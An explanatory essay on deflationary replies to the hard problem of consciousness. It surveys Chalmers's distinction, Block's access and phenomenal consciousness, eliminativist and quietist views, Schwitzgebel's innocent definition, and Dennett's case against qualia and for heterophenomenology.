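# Deflationary replies to the hard problem of consciousness, and the charge that they refuse the question

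## The hard problem, deflationary replies and the complaint against them

The hard problem of consciousness is the question of why the physical workings of a brain come with feeling at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named the problem in the 1990s, and philosophers and scientists have argued since about how to solve it and whether it exists. Some give deflationary replies, holding that nothing remains to explain once science has explained what the brain does, or why people believe they have feelings. Critics complain that people who reply this way are refusing the question.

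When someone is pinched on the arm, nerve endings in the skin fire, signals run to the spinal cord and the brain, the arm pulls away, the brain stores a memory of who did it, and the person says "ouch". A physiologist can look for the mechanism by which the nervous system does each of these things. The pinch also hurts. Why should it, if the person could presumably pull away and complain without feeling anything?

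Chalmers (1995) built a distinction on this contrast in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. The easy problems ask how a system discriminates stimuli, integrates information, reports its own internal states, directs its attention and controls its behaviour. They all concern functions, meaning the causal roles that states or processes play in producing behaviour, whether or not anything designed them for that purpose. Finding a mechanism that performs a function mostly explains it. Chalmers called these problems easy only in a relative sense, and expected the details to take a century or two to work out. The hard problem is to explain why feeling accompanies the performance of these functions.

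Chalmers uses a comparison with genes to argue that the hard problem is different. Suppose a biologist explains how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, and a listener objects that she has not explained how DNA is a gene. The listener has misunderstood the word, because a gene just is whatever stores that information and passes it on. Now suppose a neuroscientist explains how the brain detects a pinch, remembers it and reports it, and a listener objects that he has not explained why it hurts. According to Chalmers, this listener has not misunderstood any word. Much of the later dispute is about whether Chalmers is right.

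### Feeling and access

People use the word "consciousness" both for how a state feels and for what it does, so they often talk past each other. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished the two senses in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), published the same year as Chalmers's paper. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admitted that he could not define this without going in a circle and could only point to it with synonyms and examples such as seeing, smelling and having pains. He defined access consciousness by its function. A state has it if its content is ready for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. He gave speech the least weight because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

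Block thought that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness could each occur without the other, at least in principle. Suppose you are deep in conversation and notice at noon that a drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along but could reason and talk about it only from noon. He had to invent a case of access without experience. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight, which means they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but tend to be right when pressed to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who needs no pressing and simply knows that a line is there without seeing it.

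The distinction still has opponents. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, proposed treating access and a potential feel as conditions that a state must meet together to be conscious. Phillips (2026) replied, in *In defense of a distinction*, that this settles by definition whether feeling ever occurs without access, which ought to be a matter of evidence.

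### The gap, the zombie and the missing vacancy

In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the philosopher Joseph Levine had already compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that carries pain signals. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could push up the mercury in a thermometer and do everything else that heat does. Our ordinary notion of heat includes nothing more, so the explanation is complete. The firing of C-fibres also explains how pain does its job. When a sharp piece of metal breaks the skin, nerve endings fire, then C-fibres fire, and the person pulls away. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing explains why it should feel that way rather than some other way.

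Levine called this the explanatory gap. He took it to be a gap in our understanding, and did not conclude from it that materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false. But it does mean that even if pain is some physical state, we may be unable to find out which. Aliens with hydraulic nervous systems might behave exactly as we do when pinched, though "D-valves" open in them where C-fibres fire in us. Pain could then be the firing of C-fibres, which the aliens lack, or the wider state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Levine could not see what evidence would decide between the two.

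Others use zombies to argue for a stronger conclusion. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that feels nothing. If you pinch it, the same nerves fire, its arm jerks back and it says "ouch", but it feels no pain. There is little reason to think that zombies exist, and the argument does not require them to. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) sets out the argument using P for the complete physical truth about the universe and Q for some truth about feeling, such as that this pinch hurts.

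1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.

Materialists usually reject step 1 or step 2, and Chalmers classified them by which one they reject. A type-A materialist denies step 1. On this view, someone who has fully imagined a body detecting, remembering and complaining has imagined everything there is to the pain, so there is no hard problem distinct from the easy ones. Some type-A materialists say that consciousness does not exist, and others say that "conscious" just means having the right functions. Chalmers considered this difference terminological. A type-B materialist accepts step 1 and denies step 2. On this view, the concept of feeling is distinct from any concept of a function, but feeling turns out to be a physical or functional state, much as water turned out to be H2O, so zombies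 are conceivable but impossible.

The two views also differ on the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Type-A materialists say that when she first sees red, she gains at most a new ability. Type-B materialists say she learns something, but it is an old fact known in a new way.

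Anyone who goes through all three steps and concludes that feeling is not physical has to say what feeling does. This is difficult because of the causal closure of the physical, the principle that every physical event has a physical explanation. Papineau's *The Problem of Consciousness* recounts that scientists long allowed for vital forces and conscious mental forces alongside gravity and impact. Only in the middle of the twentieth century did detailed knowledge of how neurons work persuade most of them that there are no special mental forces. In the case of the pinch, the arm moved because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because nerves fired, and so on back to the fingers that did the pinching. The hurting has no place in this chain unless it is itself one of the physical events.

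Epiphenomenalists accept that physical events cause feelings, which in turn cause nothing. On this view, even when you say "that hurt", the pain plays no part in causing your words. Chalmers conceded that this is at least very odd. In his 1997 article *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, he found no fatal flaw in epiphenomenalism but wanted to avoid it if he could. One way to avoid it is to give up causal closure and let feelings act on matter. He was more drawn to the idea that experience might be a cause within a closed physical world, as the inner nature of things that physics describes only from outside.

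### The exchange of 1995 to 1997

In that 1997 article, Chalmers replied to his commentators. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published his paper on the hard problem in 1995, and 26 commentaries followed, by neuroscientists such as Francis Crick and Christof Koch, by the physicist Roger Penrose with Stuart Hameroff, and by many philosophers. About half disputed his analysis, and the others offered their own approaches.

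Chalmers wrote that the name caught on because "everyone knew what the hard problem was all along", and he did not claim to have discovered the problem. There is some support for this in a passage Block quotes from the biologist T. H. Huxley, who in 1866 found the production of consciousness by irritated nervous tissue as unaccountable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubbed his lamp. Chalmers also proposed that science should take experience as a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass and charge, and look for the laws that connect it with physical processes. He called this position naturalistic dualism, and it gave his critics a second target.

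In his reply Chalmers put one set of critics together as "reductive" or "deflationary", and they made odd company:

- Daniel Dennett was the only one who said outright that the functions are all that needs explaining. Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, called the division into easy and hard problems "a major misdirector of attention".
- Patricia Churchland saw no difference in principle between the two kinds of problem. Chalmers counted her as a type-A materialist too, while admitting that he could not be sure.
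- Thomas Clark and Valerie Hardcastle were type-B materialists, for whom feelings are real and identical with physical or functional states.
- Kieron O'Hara and Tom Scutt called their paper "There is no hard problem of consciousness". On Chalmers's reading they held nearly the opposite, that the problem is so hard that researchers should leave it alone for now.
- Mark Price located much of the trouble in our own psychology. Every causal link has something unexplained about it, he suggested, and we have merely got used to the others.

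Some of these people thought there was no further question, while others thought it had an answer or wanted to postpone it. The label hides this difference, which matters when asking who is refusing what.

Each side accused the other of assuming its conclusion. Dennett wrote in his commentary that when Chalmers tries to show why consciousness is special he "simply repeats the claim in different words". Chalmers answered in 1997 that non-circular arguments that explaining functions is enough were very hard to find. The dispute continued after the symposium. *Why are we still being hornswoggled*, a later paper, mainly argues that no one has made the case for a uniquely hard phenomenon without begging the question.

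The tone was rougher outside the journal. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, reviewed Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* along with several other books, and Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle saw his position as "a form of intellectual pathology" and that the feeling was mutual. Hardcastle, in *The Why of Consciousness*, doubted that further argument could settle the disagreement between materialists and sceptics. Chalmers found this too pessimistic, since most people he met were torn between the two sides. He instead distinguished those who think there is something to explain beyond the functions from those who do not, and thought that past a certain point the two camps might agree to disagree.

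### Four complaints

The charge of refusal is really several charges. Four come up again and again, and they are aimed at different replies.

The bluntest complaint is that the reply **denies the phenomenon**. It is aimed at type-A materialists, above all Dennett. In 1995 Chalmers wrote that such a theory "solves" the problem "by ducking the question", and in 2002 that type-A materialism "appears to deny the manifest". Searle objected to Dennett's book on the ground that subjective feelings are "the data that a theory of consciousness has to explain". The critics say that someone who asks why a pinch hurts is told that, in the sense they meant, it does not. Illusionists, who hold that introspection represents experiences as having a feel they lack, face the same complaint.

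Readers of books on the brain may also complain that the author has **answered a different question**. Chalmers described papers that open with the mystery of subjectivity, move on to a theory of reporting or introspective access, and end by optimistically declaring consciousness tractable, which leaves the reader "feeling like the victim of a bait-and-switch". One of his examples was the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised unconscious processors share information by sending it to a common workspace. This may well explain how information about the pinch becomes available to the whole system, but it leaves open why the availability of that information should hurt. Researchers who openly set feeling aside escape the charge, and Chalmers thought that Crick and Koch were among them. The charge does apply to those who offer to explain why people think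 and say that there is a hard problem (philosophers call this the meta-problem) and who regard that explanation as enough.

Clark and Hardcastle accept that pinches hurt. Critics complain instead that they assert, without explanation, that pain is a certain brain process. Chalmers called this a "solution by stipulation". He argued that biologists justified identifying genes with DNA by showing how DNA does what genes do, whereas the identity of pain with a brain process is an extra premise with no such support. He objected similarly to theorists who describe some information processing at length and then introduce experience, a step that looked to him "something like magic". Critics make the same complaint when someone says that feeling "emerges" from the brain, or that it is how the process feels from the inside.

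The remaining complaint is that the reply declares the question meaningless, or at least a confusion to get over. Dennett wrote in 2001 that the hard problem is "a theorist's illusion" that invites therapy, and Hardcastle, in a subtitle, calls the why of consciousness "a non-issue for materialists". Critics see this as the plainest refusal of the question. To them, "Why does it hurt?" looks like a good question, and they want to know what is wrong with it before they agree to stop asking.

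One reply can draw several of these complaints. Dennett's draws three, since Chalmers also took Dennett's theory of consciousness to be largely about how mental contents become reportable. Hardcastle's draws two, although she never doubted that there was a feeling to explain.

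## Consciousness as a folk term that science could drop

Some philosophers think the trouble lies in the word "consciousness", an everyday term that may not pick out any one thing that science can study. They might compare it to "vigour". A doctor can explain why one patient has strong muscles and why another gets over illnesses quickly. She has nothing to add if asked to explain vigour itself, but this is not a defect in her medicine. On this view, asking for an explanation of consciousness on top of explanations of waking, noticing, remembering and reporting is the same mistake as asking the doctor to explain vigour itself.

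Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish entity eliminativism, the view that a thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, the view that scientists should stop talking about it. A person can hold either view without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to keep talking about them because doing so helped them make predictions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted psychologists to stop talking about inner states, though he did not deny that people have them.

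The two views need different arguments. An entity eliminativist has to say what the thing would be like if it existed, and then show that nothing is like that. The description must be one its defenders accept, since otherwise the two sides are just using a word differently. Some philosophers have argued this way against beliefs. They say that a belief must have the features our everyday theory of the mind gives it, but that this theory is false, so nothing has those features and there are no beliefs. Most of the risk is in the first step, because a defender can reply that beliefs need not fit the everyday theory in every detail.

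A discourse eliminativist has to show that talk of consciousness does harm, for instance by producing disputes that nobody can settle. That is rarely enough, since scientists do not usually give up a way of working until they have a better one. So the discourse eliminativist also has to offer a replacement and show that it serves science better.

### One word for several things

Kathleen Wilkes argued in the 1980s that the word "consciousness" lumps together too many different things to be of much use to psychology, and noted that the ancient Greeks managed without an equivalent. Georges Rey has a related view, which the illusionist Keith Frankish (2016) summarises in *Not Disillusioned*. Rey distinguishes a weak kind of consciousness, consisting of certain processes of attention and inner awareness, from a strong kind that requires something more, which nobody can specify or test for. He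 compares the strong kind to the sky, which people need a word for in daily life but no physicist tries to weigh.

Irvine makes a more detailed case in her book *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept*, starting from how psychologists decide whether someone has consciously seen something. One method is to flash a shape briefly, cover it with another pattern and make the person choose between "square" and "circle". From many such choices the experimenter calculates how sensitive the person is to the shape. The results are stable and free of bias, but by this measure people often count as seeing things they insist they did not see. The other method is to ask people what they saw or how sure they are, or to let them bet on their answers. This comes closer to what people themselves would call conscious, but the results vary with how the experimenter asks, and the method probably misses some experiences.

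Forced choices and cautious reports regularly disagree, and this affects brain research. Researchers look for the neural basis of consciousness by checking which brain activity goes with a positive result on their chosen measure. Forced choices tend to lead them to early sensory processing, and cautious reports to later activity that depends on attention. Irvine sees no acceptable way to choose between the measures, because simply picking one would settle by definition what the research set out to discover. She also thinks that the various mechanisms have no more in common than any arbitrary collection of mechanisms of perception and thought. She proposes that scientists replace the term "consciousness" with names for what they measure, such as performance on forced choices or confidence in a report.

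Early thermometers also disagreed with one another, but physicists kept the concept of temperature and improved the instruments and the theory together. Irvine's case therefore depends on a prediction that research on consciousness will not improve in the same way. She may be right, but the prediction does not imply that feelings do not exist, and Irvine and Sprevak are clear that her position leaves that question open.

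Some researchers have a narrower reason for dropping talk of phenomenal consciousness. An experimenter can detect a feeling only through something it enables the person to do, such as answer a question or press a button. That makes it very hard to find a feeling without what Block calls access. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that whether people have experiences they cannot report "does not seem to be, at this stage, a scientifically addressable question".

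### Too vague for a yes or no

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, tries to get past the usual exchange of intuitions with a formal argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as there being "something it is like" to be an entity, are imprecise.
2. People who ask "Is this computer program conscious?" assume that there is a correct answer, so they use the word as if it were precise.
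3. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort the vast majority of entities by whether, and how far, they have it.
4. Nobody could do this with an imprecise definition, however much they knew.
5. So consciousness, as the property that people ask about, does not exist.

Anthis illustrates the point with an invented word. Suppose someone shows you a sheet of circles, triangles and squiggles, points to one and says "That is a baltad". You cannot tell which of the others are baltads, and further examples will not help if the speaker has no rule in mind. Each of us can point to our own experience in the same way. Anthis accepts that there is something there to point to, but denies that pointing picks out a property that a honeybee either has or lacks. We can find out which mental capacities the bee has, but after that we can only decide which of them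 to count as consciousness, much as astronomers decided that planets do not count as stars.

Brian Tomasik takes a similar view in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014). He thinks that people who ask whether insects feel pain should describe how insects behave and what their nervous systems do, rather than look for a yes or a no. He regards these findings as part of what the word "pain" means, not as clues to a further fact.

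Anthis and Tomasik seem to disagree about very little except wording, but they fall on opposite sides of the distinction between entity and discourse eliminativism. Anthis says that consciousness does not exist but advises people to keep the word for now, because no other word serves the same purpose. Tomasik says that consciousness exists but wants to replace the word with more exact ones, such as "globally available" for information that reaches the brain's centres of speech, memory and action.

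The obvious objection is that plenty of vague things exist. A commenter on *Consciousness semanticism*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about the paper, pointed out that people disagree about where the Appalachian Mountains begin and end, but nobody concludes that the mountains do not exist. Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness do not exist by his definition either. He thinks this does no harm, because nobody spends decades researching whether a raincoat is really wet. But then "does not exist" is a much milder claim than it sounds. He also says that readers who dislike his definition of existence can take him to mean that consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be. That is plausible for honeybees, but much less so for a person who has just been pinched.

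Anthis's argument also depends on the claim that examples alone cannot settle which property a word refers to. People pointed at lumps of gold for thousands of years before chemists discovered what the lumps had in common. On one well-known view of language, they were talking about gold all along. Anthis thinks there was nothing to discover until people had decided what gold was. If experiences have a common nature, as lumps of gold do, pointing at a few of them may be enough to settle what "consciousness" refers to.

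### "No comment"

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, accepts the word "conscious" as long as it stands for functions, but he objects to "phenomenal". Physicists define their technical terms, he argues, whereas philosophers introduce this one with a circle of synonyms, explaining "phenomenal" as "qualitative", "qualitative" as "feely", and "feely" as "phenomenal". The phrase "what it is like" also appears outside philosophy, as when pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but Mandik doubts that they are attributing a special kind of property to their mental states. As far as he knows, only philosophers turn the phrase into "there is something it is like".

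Someone who believes in phenomenal properties can still look inward and say "I mean properties like that". Mandik answers with an image from Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box, calls whatever is in it a "beetle", and cannot look into anyone else's. For all anyone knows, the boxes contain different things, or some are empty. He concludes that terms like "qualia" and "phenomenal" have too little content for it to be informative to say that such things exist or that they don't. Asked whether they exist or are an illusion, he says "No comment", a position he calls qualia quietism.

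Frankish is sympathetic but thinks Mandik overstates the case. People pick up the idea of a phenomenal property by attending to how pain feels or coffee smells, by imagining zombies, and by puzzling over questions such as where the colour of an after-image is. Children come up with some of these puzzles unprompted. The resulting idea may be muddled, Frankish says, but it has enough content for people to deny that it refers to anything real. He also finds quietism unhelpful as therapy, and compares it to a comedy sketch in which a psychiatrist's only advice to a neurotic patient is "Stop it!"

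### Is the sleepwalker conscious?

Suppose a woman walks downstairs in her sleep, steers round a chair and pours herself a glass of water. On the way she stubs her toe and mutters "ouch". Her brother, who is watching, wonders whether she is conscious.

The brother could be asking at least five questions, counting Block's two senses. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, distinguish three others: a creature's being conscious, its being conscious of something, and a mental state's being conscious. Mandik and Weisberg, in *Type-Q Materialism*, describe a man who storms around the house snarling that he isn't mad, and only later becomes conscious of his anger.

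| What "conscious" might mean | The question without the word | How he could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Is her brain in a waking state? | Record its electrical activity |
| Aware of her surroundings | Does the sight of the chair guide her steps? | Move the chair |
| Able to reason and talk about what she perceives | Could she say what she is doing, or change her plan if the tap ran dry? | Talk to her, or turn off the water |
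| Aware of her own state | Does she notice that she is thirsty? | Ask her |
| Feeling something | Does her toe hurt? | Unclear |

Irvine and Tomasik are right that four of these questions are better asked without the word "conscious". The questions can have different answers, since a woman who avoids the chair may be unable to say what she is doing. If the recording shows a mixture of sleeping and waking patterns, the brother will also have to split the question of whether she is awake. Once he has these answers, it would be silly to keep arguing about whether she is "really" conscious in any of the four senses.

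The question "Does her toe hurt?" would also survive if science dropped the word "consciousness", because it doesn't contain the word. Tomasik's essay implies that the brother should answer it by describing what happens in her nerves and brain, whether she limps and what she says, and should not expect a further yes or no. Anthis could add that she may be a borderline case. Both replies are reasonable while she is half asleep, but they seem less reasonable the next morning, when she stubs the same toe wide awake.

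### Schwitzgebel's examples

Eric Schwitzgebel believes in phenomenal consciousness, but he admits in a blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), that the term sounds a bit suspicious because it is technical and recent. In the published version, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, he looks for a definition that avoids Mandik's circle of synonyms. He thinks the concept is too simple to define by breaking it into parts, and that it can't be defined by its causal role because philosophers disagree about whether it has one.

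The remaining option is to define phenomenal consciousness by example. If you gave tables, chairs and lamps as examples of furniture, and doors, sinks and toys as non-examples, most people could then tell that a dresser is furniture. Schwitzgebel's positive examples of phenomenal consciousness include the taste of a drink, a headache, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include fingernail growth, growth hormone release, and your standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" when someone asks for six times four. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature, in ordinary thinking about the mind, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

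Schwitzgebel's definition of consciousness has to leave room to wonder whether snails have experiences, or whether experience is a physical process. The wondering may be brief, as when you wonder whether a curve crosses the x axis and then calculate the answer. The definition does not require feelings to be private, indescribable or non-physical, and he guesses that feelings in general are none of these. But it fails if its examples have nothing important in common.

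In *Inflate and Explode* (2020), Schwitzgebel uses this definition against the eliminativists. One way to deny that there are any Xs is to assume that an X must have some property and then show that nothing has it. This works for ghosts, which must be immaterial, but not for heroes, who need not be morally flawless. Schwitzgebel thinks Dennett, Frankish and others make the same kind of mistake about consciousness as someone who denies that there are heroes. They assume that it must be infallibly known, say, or irreducible to anything physical, and refute only this inflated version. He compares them to a 16th-century astronomer who concludes from Copernicus that the Earth does not exist, because the Earth is by definition the motionless centre of the universe. He also blames believers in consciousness, who point to the experience that everyone has while attaching their own theories to it.

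This objection targets the entity eliminativist's first step, and it succeeds against many of the arguments it is aimed at. It fails against one that Irvine and Sprevak constructed, which picks out feelings by example, as Schwitzgebel does. In their argument, a surgeon operates on Lara's brain while she sleeps, and when she wakes, things she remembers looking blue now look yellow. Either the feel of her experiences has changed, or only her memories of how things looked have changed. She cannot tell which by introspection. Brain scans showing that the surgeon altered only her memory system would not help unless she knew whether feeling arises before or after memory has its effect, and nobody knows that. So she cannot detect even what looks like a dramatic change in feeling. The argument's conclusion is that we should not believe in something that makes no detectable difference.

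Irvine and Sprevak themselves point out two weaknesses in the argument. It does not explain why we still seem to have feelings, and it creates a difficulty for Lara only because she has to compare today with yesterday. Someone looking at green grass under a blue sky can tell that the two look different without relying on memory. The second point seems to me to refute the claim that we know nothing about our own feelings, though it does not show that we know them infallibly.

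Frankish answers Schwitzgebel differently. He thinks the definition identifies what a theory of consciousness should explain in terms both sides can accept, and he calls this a "neutral explanandum". But because it is neutral, he says, it is not substantive enough to count against illusionism. Illusionists agree that headaches and tastes exist and may share some feature, and they add that this feature disposes us to judge that the states have a special feel. Schwitzgebel replied that he could not see why his definition was not substantive.

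In 2023 Frankish wrote a dialogue to challenge the assumption that the examples used to define consciousness have an obvious feature in common, and Downes (2023) summarises it in *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith*. When asked what seeing blue and feeling pain share, the ordinary person has no real answer beyond saying that seeing blue is just seeing blue. Kammerer (2025) argues in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* that the supposedly innocent definitions are loaded, because the concept they lead us to implicitly carries the troublesome commitments.

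Frankish is right that a definition both realists and illusionists accept cannot decide between them, but such a definition does weaken the case for saying nothing about consciousness. If the two sides can agree on what they are trying to explain, they have a shared subject to discuss, whatever they think of the word "phenomenal".

### Why does it hurt?

The hard problem can be stated without the word "consciousness", by asking why it hurts when certain nerves fire. A person can ask this about one clear case of pain without deciding whether honeybees feel anything or what pains have in common with tastes. Conflicting measures of consciousness and its unclear boundaries make it hard to say which other states and creatures belong with that case, but they do not explain why the pain hurts.

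Irvine, like Crick and Koch, escapes the charge of refusing the question because she proposes only a way to run a science. Anthis goes further and says there is no hard problem about what each of us points to in our own experience, because it is "simply a datum". But people often ask for explanations of data, such as the fact that apples fall.

Mandik's position allows a better reply. He could say that "it hurts", in everyday use, means that she is in a state that makes her pull away, complain and want it to stop, so explaining all this explains why it hurts. If she says that she means something more, he can ask what, and she will probably say "the feel of it" and begin a circle of definitions. Schwitzgebel's examples show that she is talking about something, but they leave open whether there is more to it than its functions. The dispute now depends on whether the functions are all there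 is to pain, which replacing a word cannot settle. Dennett argued directly that they are.

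## Dennett's case that explaining the functions explains everything

Dennett defended this view for thirty years, and he began by attacking the idea that experiences have special felt qualities. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, took his title from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, where "to quine" means to insist that something real or important does not exist. The title was ironic, but he meant the denial. He accepted that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties. He denied that any of the properties are special in the ways philosophers had claimed for qualia. There were four of these:

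- Qualia are ineffable. However well you describe the taste of milk, you cannot tell anyone exactly how it tastes to you.
- They are intrinsic. The taste is what it is regardless of anything else, including whether you like it.
- They are private. No test lets anyone compare how milk tastes to you with how it tastes to them.
- They are directly known. You know how milk tastes to you just by tasting it.

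### The coffee tasters

Dennett's best-known example is about Chase and Sanborn, two tasters who have to keep the flavour of Maxwell House coffee the same from year to year. After six years neither likes it any more. Chase says the coffee tastes just as it did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his sense of taste, so he no longer gets the taste he loved.

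Either man could be wrong. The coffee's taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may misremember how the coffee used to taste, much as adults who return to their first classroom find the desks smaller than they remembered. Tests would help in extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, nobody should trust his comparison with six years ago. But every test records a judgement, which depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste. When the changes are small, no test can show which of the two has changed.

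Dennett thought that physiology would not separate the two explanations either. Suppose a surgeon crosses Chase's nerves so that sugar tastes salty to him, and Chase slowly adapts until he talks and behaves as he did before. Physiologists then find that the adjustment happened where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to him, but he now remembers it as always having tasted that way. Or the comparison may happen before he experiences the taste, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again. Chase cannot settle the question, because the physiologists set out to check his opinion.

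On this account, Chase knows whether his qualia have changed about as well as he knows whether he has a fever. He has a hunch, but someone with a thermometer has better evidence. So he does not know his qualia directly.

Chase can avoid this conclusion by agreeing with his wife, who says that once you add the dislike you change the experience. Beer drinkers say something similar when they insist they would have given up beer if it had kept tasting like the first sip. On this view, Chase knows at once that the taste has changed, because he knows he stopped liking it. But now the taste depends partly on his reaction to it, so it is not intrinsic. Dennett called this choice the heart of his case. He thought that ordinary thinking about tastes had never settled whether a taste includes our reactions to it, and that a defender of qualia who settles it either way has to give up one of the four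 properties.

He also doubted that there must be a right answer. People who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down adapt after several days. Have they turned the picture the right way up, or left it upside down and adjusted everything else? Dennett thought only someone who believes in an inner picture would insist on an answer. He saw the same difficulty in reports on neurological patients. One man could sort colours without error, but he could not name the colours he saw and had no idea that anything was wrong. When Dennett asked philosophers what had happened to such patients' qualia, some gave confident answers that contradicted one another, and others did not know what to say.

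Dennett replaced qualia with an account based on how much information our senses pick up. A birdwatcher may have read that an osprey gives a series of short, sharp whistles, but on first hearing one she learns something she cannot put into words, because the sound contains so much information. Dennett compared this to the Rosenberg spy case, in which two agents could recognise each other by carrying matching halves of a torn Jell-O box. No practical description captures the shape of the torn edge, so the easiest way to convey it is to show the half that fits. Our senses are like that half, and the taste of coffee is hard to describe for the same unmysterious reason. Practice can make such things easier to describe. The low string of a guitar sounds like a single note until you play its octave harmonic separately, after which you can hear the harmonic in the open string.

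### Classic and diet qualia

Many realists (people who believe in phenomenal consciousness) replied that they had never claimed all four properties. The philosopher Michael Tye, quoted by Irvine and Sprevak, agreed that intrinsic qualia are "a philosophical myth" but thought it very hard to deny qualia in the broad sense of what it is like to have an experience. Frankish calls qualia with the special properties on Dennett's list "classic qualia" and those with only the feel "diet qualia". Schwitzgebel's definition by example is a careful version of the diet notion. *Hidden Qualia* offers another, defining qualia as whatever mental qualities we associate with experiences of redness, pain, satisfaction and déjà vu.

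Dennett had expected this reply. Sydney Shoemaker had defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another, and Dennett asked which features those were. Visual experiences resemble one another physiologically, but Shoemaker did not count this because nobody can introspect it. Some of Dennett's visual experiences also tended to make him think about going to bed. He could introspect that, so he asked whether it was a phenomenal feature. He suspected that anyone who tried to say what "phenomenal" means would end up appealing to the special properties again.

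Frankish (2012) argued in *Quining diet qualia* that if you remove from qualia everything intrinsic, ineffable and subjective, no felt residue remains. He compared diet qualia, the supposed residue, with zero qualia, meaning whatever properties of an experience lead the person having it to judge that it has classic qualia. Even someone who thinks that feeling is an illusion can believe in zero qualia, so diet qualia must be something more. Frankish could not see what more they could be without becoming classic qualia again.

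One possible answer is that a diet quale can exist without anyone making a judgement about it. If you pinch a dog, it presumably hurts, though the dog has no opinion about whether its pain is intrinsic or private. Frankish could reply that the dog's state has the properties that lead humans to make those judgements, even though the dog doesn't make them. But then he has to explain why we should identify the dog's state by judgements that no dog makes. It is simpler to say that the pinch hurts, which is what the diet notion was supposed to capture.

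### Lara's colours

Irvine and Sprevak accept that the coffee tasters do not refute diet qualia. They repair Dennett's argument with the case of Lara, who finds after brain surgery that blue things look yellow. Their version needs no list of special properties. It also avoids gradual changes, since a realist can easily admit that people lose track of a taste over six years.

Lara cannot tell by introspection whether her colour experiences have changed (hypothesis Q) or only her memories of earlier ones have (hypothesis R). Irvine and Sprevak therefore suppose that she has a completed neuroscience and full scans of her brain from before and after the operation, and that her senses and memory use separate parts of the brain. Even then, what she can conclude from the scans depends on whether the experience arises before or after her brain draws on its memories.

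| What the surgeon altered | If experience comes before memory | If experience comes after memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only her senses | Q is more likely | Q or R |
| Only her memory | R is more likely | Q or R |

Lara does not know which column she is in. To find out, neuroscientists would have to match events in her brain with her reports of her experience, but those reports are what is in doubt. Irvine and Sprevak infer that qualia make no detectable difference to anything, and that we should not believe in them.

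This last step is too quick. Lara's experience and her memory may both affect what she says, even if nobody can separate their contributions. Similarly, a man who weighs himself while holding his dog cannot work out the dog's weight from the total alone, but the dog still affects the total. Irvine and Sprevak need a further reason to think that the experience contributes nothing.

They also admit that the argument does not explain why we still seem to have qualia, and that it does not apply to someone who compares green grass with a blue sky at a single glance.

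Dennett had often heard people say that they at least know how it is with them right now. He compared them to a man in Wittgenstein who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by putting his hand on top of his head. Dennett thought such people had said nothing that could be wrong. This is a good reply to someone who refuses to say anything further, but the person looking at the grass and the sky also says that one looks different from the other. Someone who is pinched on one arm and stroked on the other can likewise say which one hurts. The cases of Lara and the coffee tasters show that we are bad at tracking feelings over time, and perhaps that some questions about them have no answer, but not that we have no feelings to track.

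### Reports as data

How should scientists study feelings if people can be wrong about them? Dennett's answer was heterophenomenology, the study of how things seem to someone other than the investigator. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, explains how an experimenter gets from noises to data:

1. The experimenter records the sounds that the subject makes, or the buttons she presses.
2. He interprets them as speech acts. "It hurts more than last time" is a report, and a grunt may not be.
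3. He works out which beliefs the speech acts express.
4. He assembles the beliefs into a description of the world according to the subject, much as a reader works out what is true in a novel without asking whether it really happened.

The experimenter then adds everything he can find out about the subject's brain and surroundings. Dennett thought the result would leave out nothing about consciousness, subjective or objective. He gave subjects "total, dictatorial authority" over how things seem to them, but none over what is actually going on inside them.

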